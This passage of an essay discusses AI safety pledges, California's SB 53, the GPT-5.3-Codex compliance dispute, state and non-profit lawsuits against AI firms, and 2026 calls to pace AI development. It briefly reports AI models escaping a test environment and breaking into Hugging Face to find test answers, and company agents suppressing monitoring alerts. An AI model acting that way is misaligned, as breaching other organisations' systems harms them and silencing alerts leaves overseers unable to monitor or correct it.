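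Better auditing therefore makes careless pledges riskier, which is part of its purpose. It appeals most to companies that expect to keep their pledges and want to be believed. Volunteering for a demanding audit is also some evidence that a company is confident, as long as it cannot pick an easy auditor or suppress a bad report.

### California's law and the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and made some published promises enforceable. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists what a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards, cybersecurity and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law largely lets each company decide what to promise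 on these subjects.

Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Private citizens cannot sue over non-compliance. But the law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and lets them sue if their employer retaliates. These protections could matter more than the penalties, because outsiders learned about OpenAI's missing computing power from people who had been afraid of losing their equity.

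The first prominent allegation came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had classified as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the new law. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards to prevent such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. According to the Midas Project, OpenAI did not appear to have those safeguards in place before the release.

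OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had clarified the matter in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. Gallagher counters that OpenAI acknowledged it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, and that the introduction to its own safety report said it was "activating associated safeguards". Outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the framework was unambiguous.

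An auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI used. Whether the framework required more is a question of interpretation, and no independent body was responsible for answering it before the model went on sale. Under SB 53, a court might eventually have to decide. It is unclear whether the attorney general ever took up the allegation, so it remains unproven.

The dispute also shows that giving companies' own words legal force can reward vagueness, because the state can prove a violation of a precise framework more easily than of a vague one, whose meaning the developer can dispute. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company that Gallagher says was valued at $730 billion, but lawyers may still advise caution. A law that set minimum content for frameworks would reduce the incentive to be vague.

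SB 53 also failed to cover the most serious incident of the year. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to KQED, they had reasoned that the site might hold the answers to the test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports the incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

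In August OpenAI asked California to close part of that gap. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI had lobbied against the law the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might help prevent a disaster, but might also hinder OpenAI's competitors and reassure regulators after the attack.

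If that was part of the aim, it did not stop California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, from suing OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the case relies on public nuisance and on a law against unfair or fraudulent business practices. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta called the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the disputed practices, which could cost it far more than a penalty under SB 53. The Associated Press account mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex.

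This is backlash by any definition, but OpenAI's promises account for only part of it. The accusation of deception depends on what the company said, but the state could have made the nuisance claim, which is about what the models did, even if OpenAI had never promised anything.

The case also complicates the advice to admit failings, because a prosecutor can use an admission as evidence even if readers in an experiment may forgive it. Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that AI agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Companies will have less reason to volunteer such reports if courts give them no credit for it.

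### The 2026 calls to slow AI development

The same mixture of promises, conditions and requests appeared in the campaign to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

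The companies' leaders mostly described what everyone should do, rather than promising to slow down themselves. Hassabis had proposed a US-led standards body in July, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises American brokers. By mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht. Musk suggested that rival companies, including three or four from China, should test one another's models. Neither an industry body nor testing by rivals would work unless competitors took part.

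Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and critics soon complained that the assessors had much less. OpenAI also supported the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require leading developers to have outside evaluators working in-house. If the bill became law, evaluators would depend less on each company's goodwill, and OpenAI's rivals would have to accept them too.

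Amodei called for stricter rules than Anthropic promised to follow. In a second essay in November, he proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories, and giving the government power to block risky training. It would also make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Besides delaying its next model, Anthropic promised at the end of the month to wait only 14 days.

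The wait that Anthropic imposed on itself is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wanted the law to impose on everyone. These positions are consistent, because a delay hurts a company much less if its competitors have to wait too, though a critic could still call them hypocritical. Anthropic needs to explain this clearly, because people may not notice the distinction. In its headline, Scripps News said the company was "pausing the release of advanced AI models", which sounds like a much bigger promise.

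Asking for regulation also drew criticism. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance departments and smaller ones may not be able to. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mainly affect the few companies able to build them. Exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties, as SB 53 does, would also weaken the charge.

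A company can better answer the charge that it is trying to hold back its rivals if it accepts some restrictions before the law requires them. Anthropic gains no advantage by waiting 14 days when its rivals do not, so the wait is hard to explain as an attempt to hold them back. A company gives up much less when it asks for regulation without promising anything itself, particularly if the government is unlikely to grant the request. Rubio-Licht notes that the Trump administration does not believe AI poses the kind of risks the industry describes.

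Outside evaluators could also check that Anthropic waits the full 14 days. In his September essay, Amodei called for evaluators who could "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments". Without a new law or its rivals' agreement, Anthropic could publicly define when a model counts as newly trained and let an outside evaluator report whether it waited.

Opponents are also using the leaders' warnings to argue that the companies knew of the danger and carried on. On 12 November, non-profit groups including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

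Company lawyers may conclude that executives should stop talking about catastrophe. Their silence would deprive the public and legislators of a warning from people who know the technology well, and it might not protect the companies much. The models would be just as dangerous. Plaintiffs in American lawsuits can also usually demand relevant internal documents, so executives who kept quiet in public might still have to explain what they had written to one another.
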